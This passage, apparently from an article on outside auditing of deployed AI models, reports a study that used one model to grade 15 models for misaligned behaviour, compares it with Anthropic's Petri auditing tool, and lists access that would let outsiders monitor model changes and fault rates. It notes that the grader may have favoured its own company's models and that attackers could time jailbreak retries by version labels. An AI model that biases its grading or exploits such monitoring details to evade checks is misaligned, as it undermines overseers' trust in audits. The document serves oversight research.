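Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 of the prompts on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an auditing tool made by Anthropic, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's (a correlation of 0.97). This suggests that a newspaper or university could rank models with public data at modest cost. It should use graders from several companies, though, because OpenAI's grader may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the grader instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

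### What access would close the gap

Outsiders can already detect that an API model has changed, and can compare two versions on any subject they choose. They have much more trouble establishing what changed, whether ChatGPT's ordinary users are affected, and how often a fault occurs. A few kinds of access would help with each:

- **A version label on every answer, including in the chat product.** The label would change whenever the provider altered the weights, system prompt, filters or routing. It would have shown Kirgis and colleagues whether their October tests came after the update.
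- **An API endpoint that reproduces the chat product.** Kirgis and colleagues ask for this. It would need the same system prompt, filters and routing, and would let a tester run thousands of conversations instead of 28 copied by hand.
- **Old versions that stay available.** Narayanan and Kapoor could check the prime-number result within days because both snapshots still existed. They noted that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months.
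- **Newer public conversations.** Sheahan and Carroll call for collections that users have agreed to share, that include long tasks with tools, and that companies have checked against their private data.
- **Counts from real use.** For each fault, version and week, a provider could publish the number of replies it graded and the number it found faulty.

The first three require no user data, so privacy is no reason to withhold them. Attackers might use a label to learn when to retry their jailbreaks, but they can already learn that from the endpoint tests for a few cents a year.

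The counts would still depend on the company's own graders and definitions. The company could instead let an outside auditor run its own graders on a random sample of conversations inside the company's systems and take away only the totals. The auditor could then measure faults that the company doesn't track, and nobody outside the company would need to read a private conversation. But someone with permission would still have to read some of the marked conversations to check the auditor's graders.
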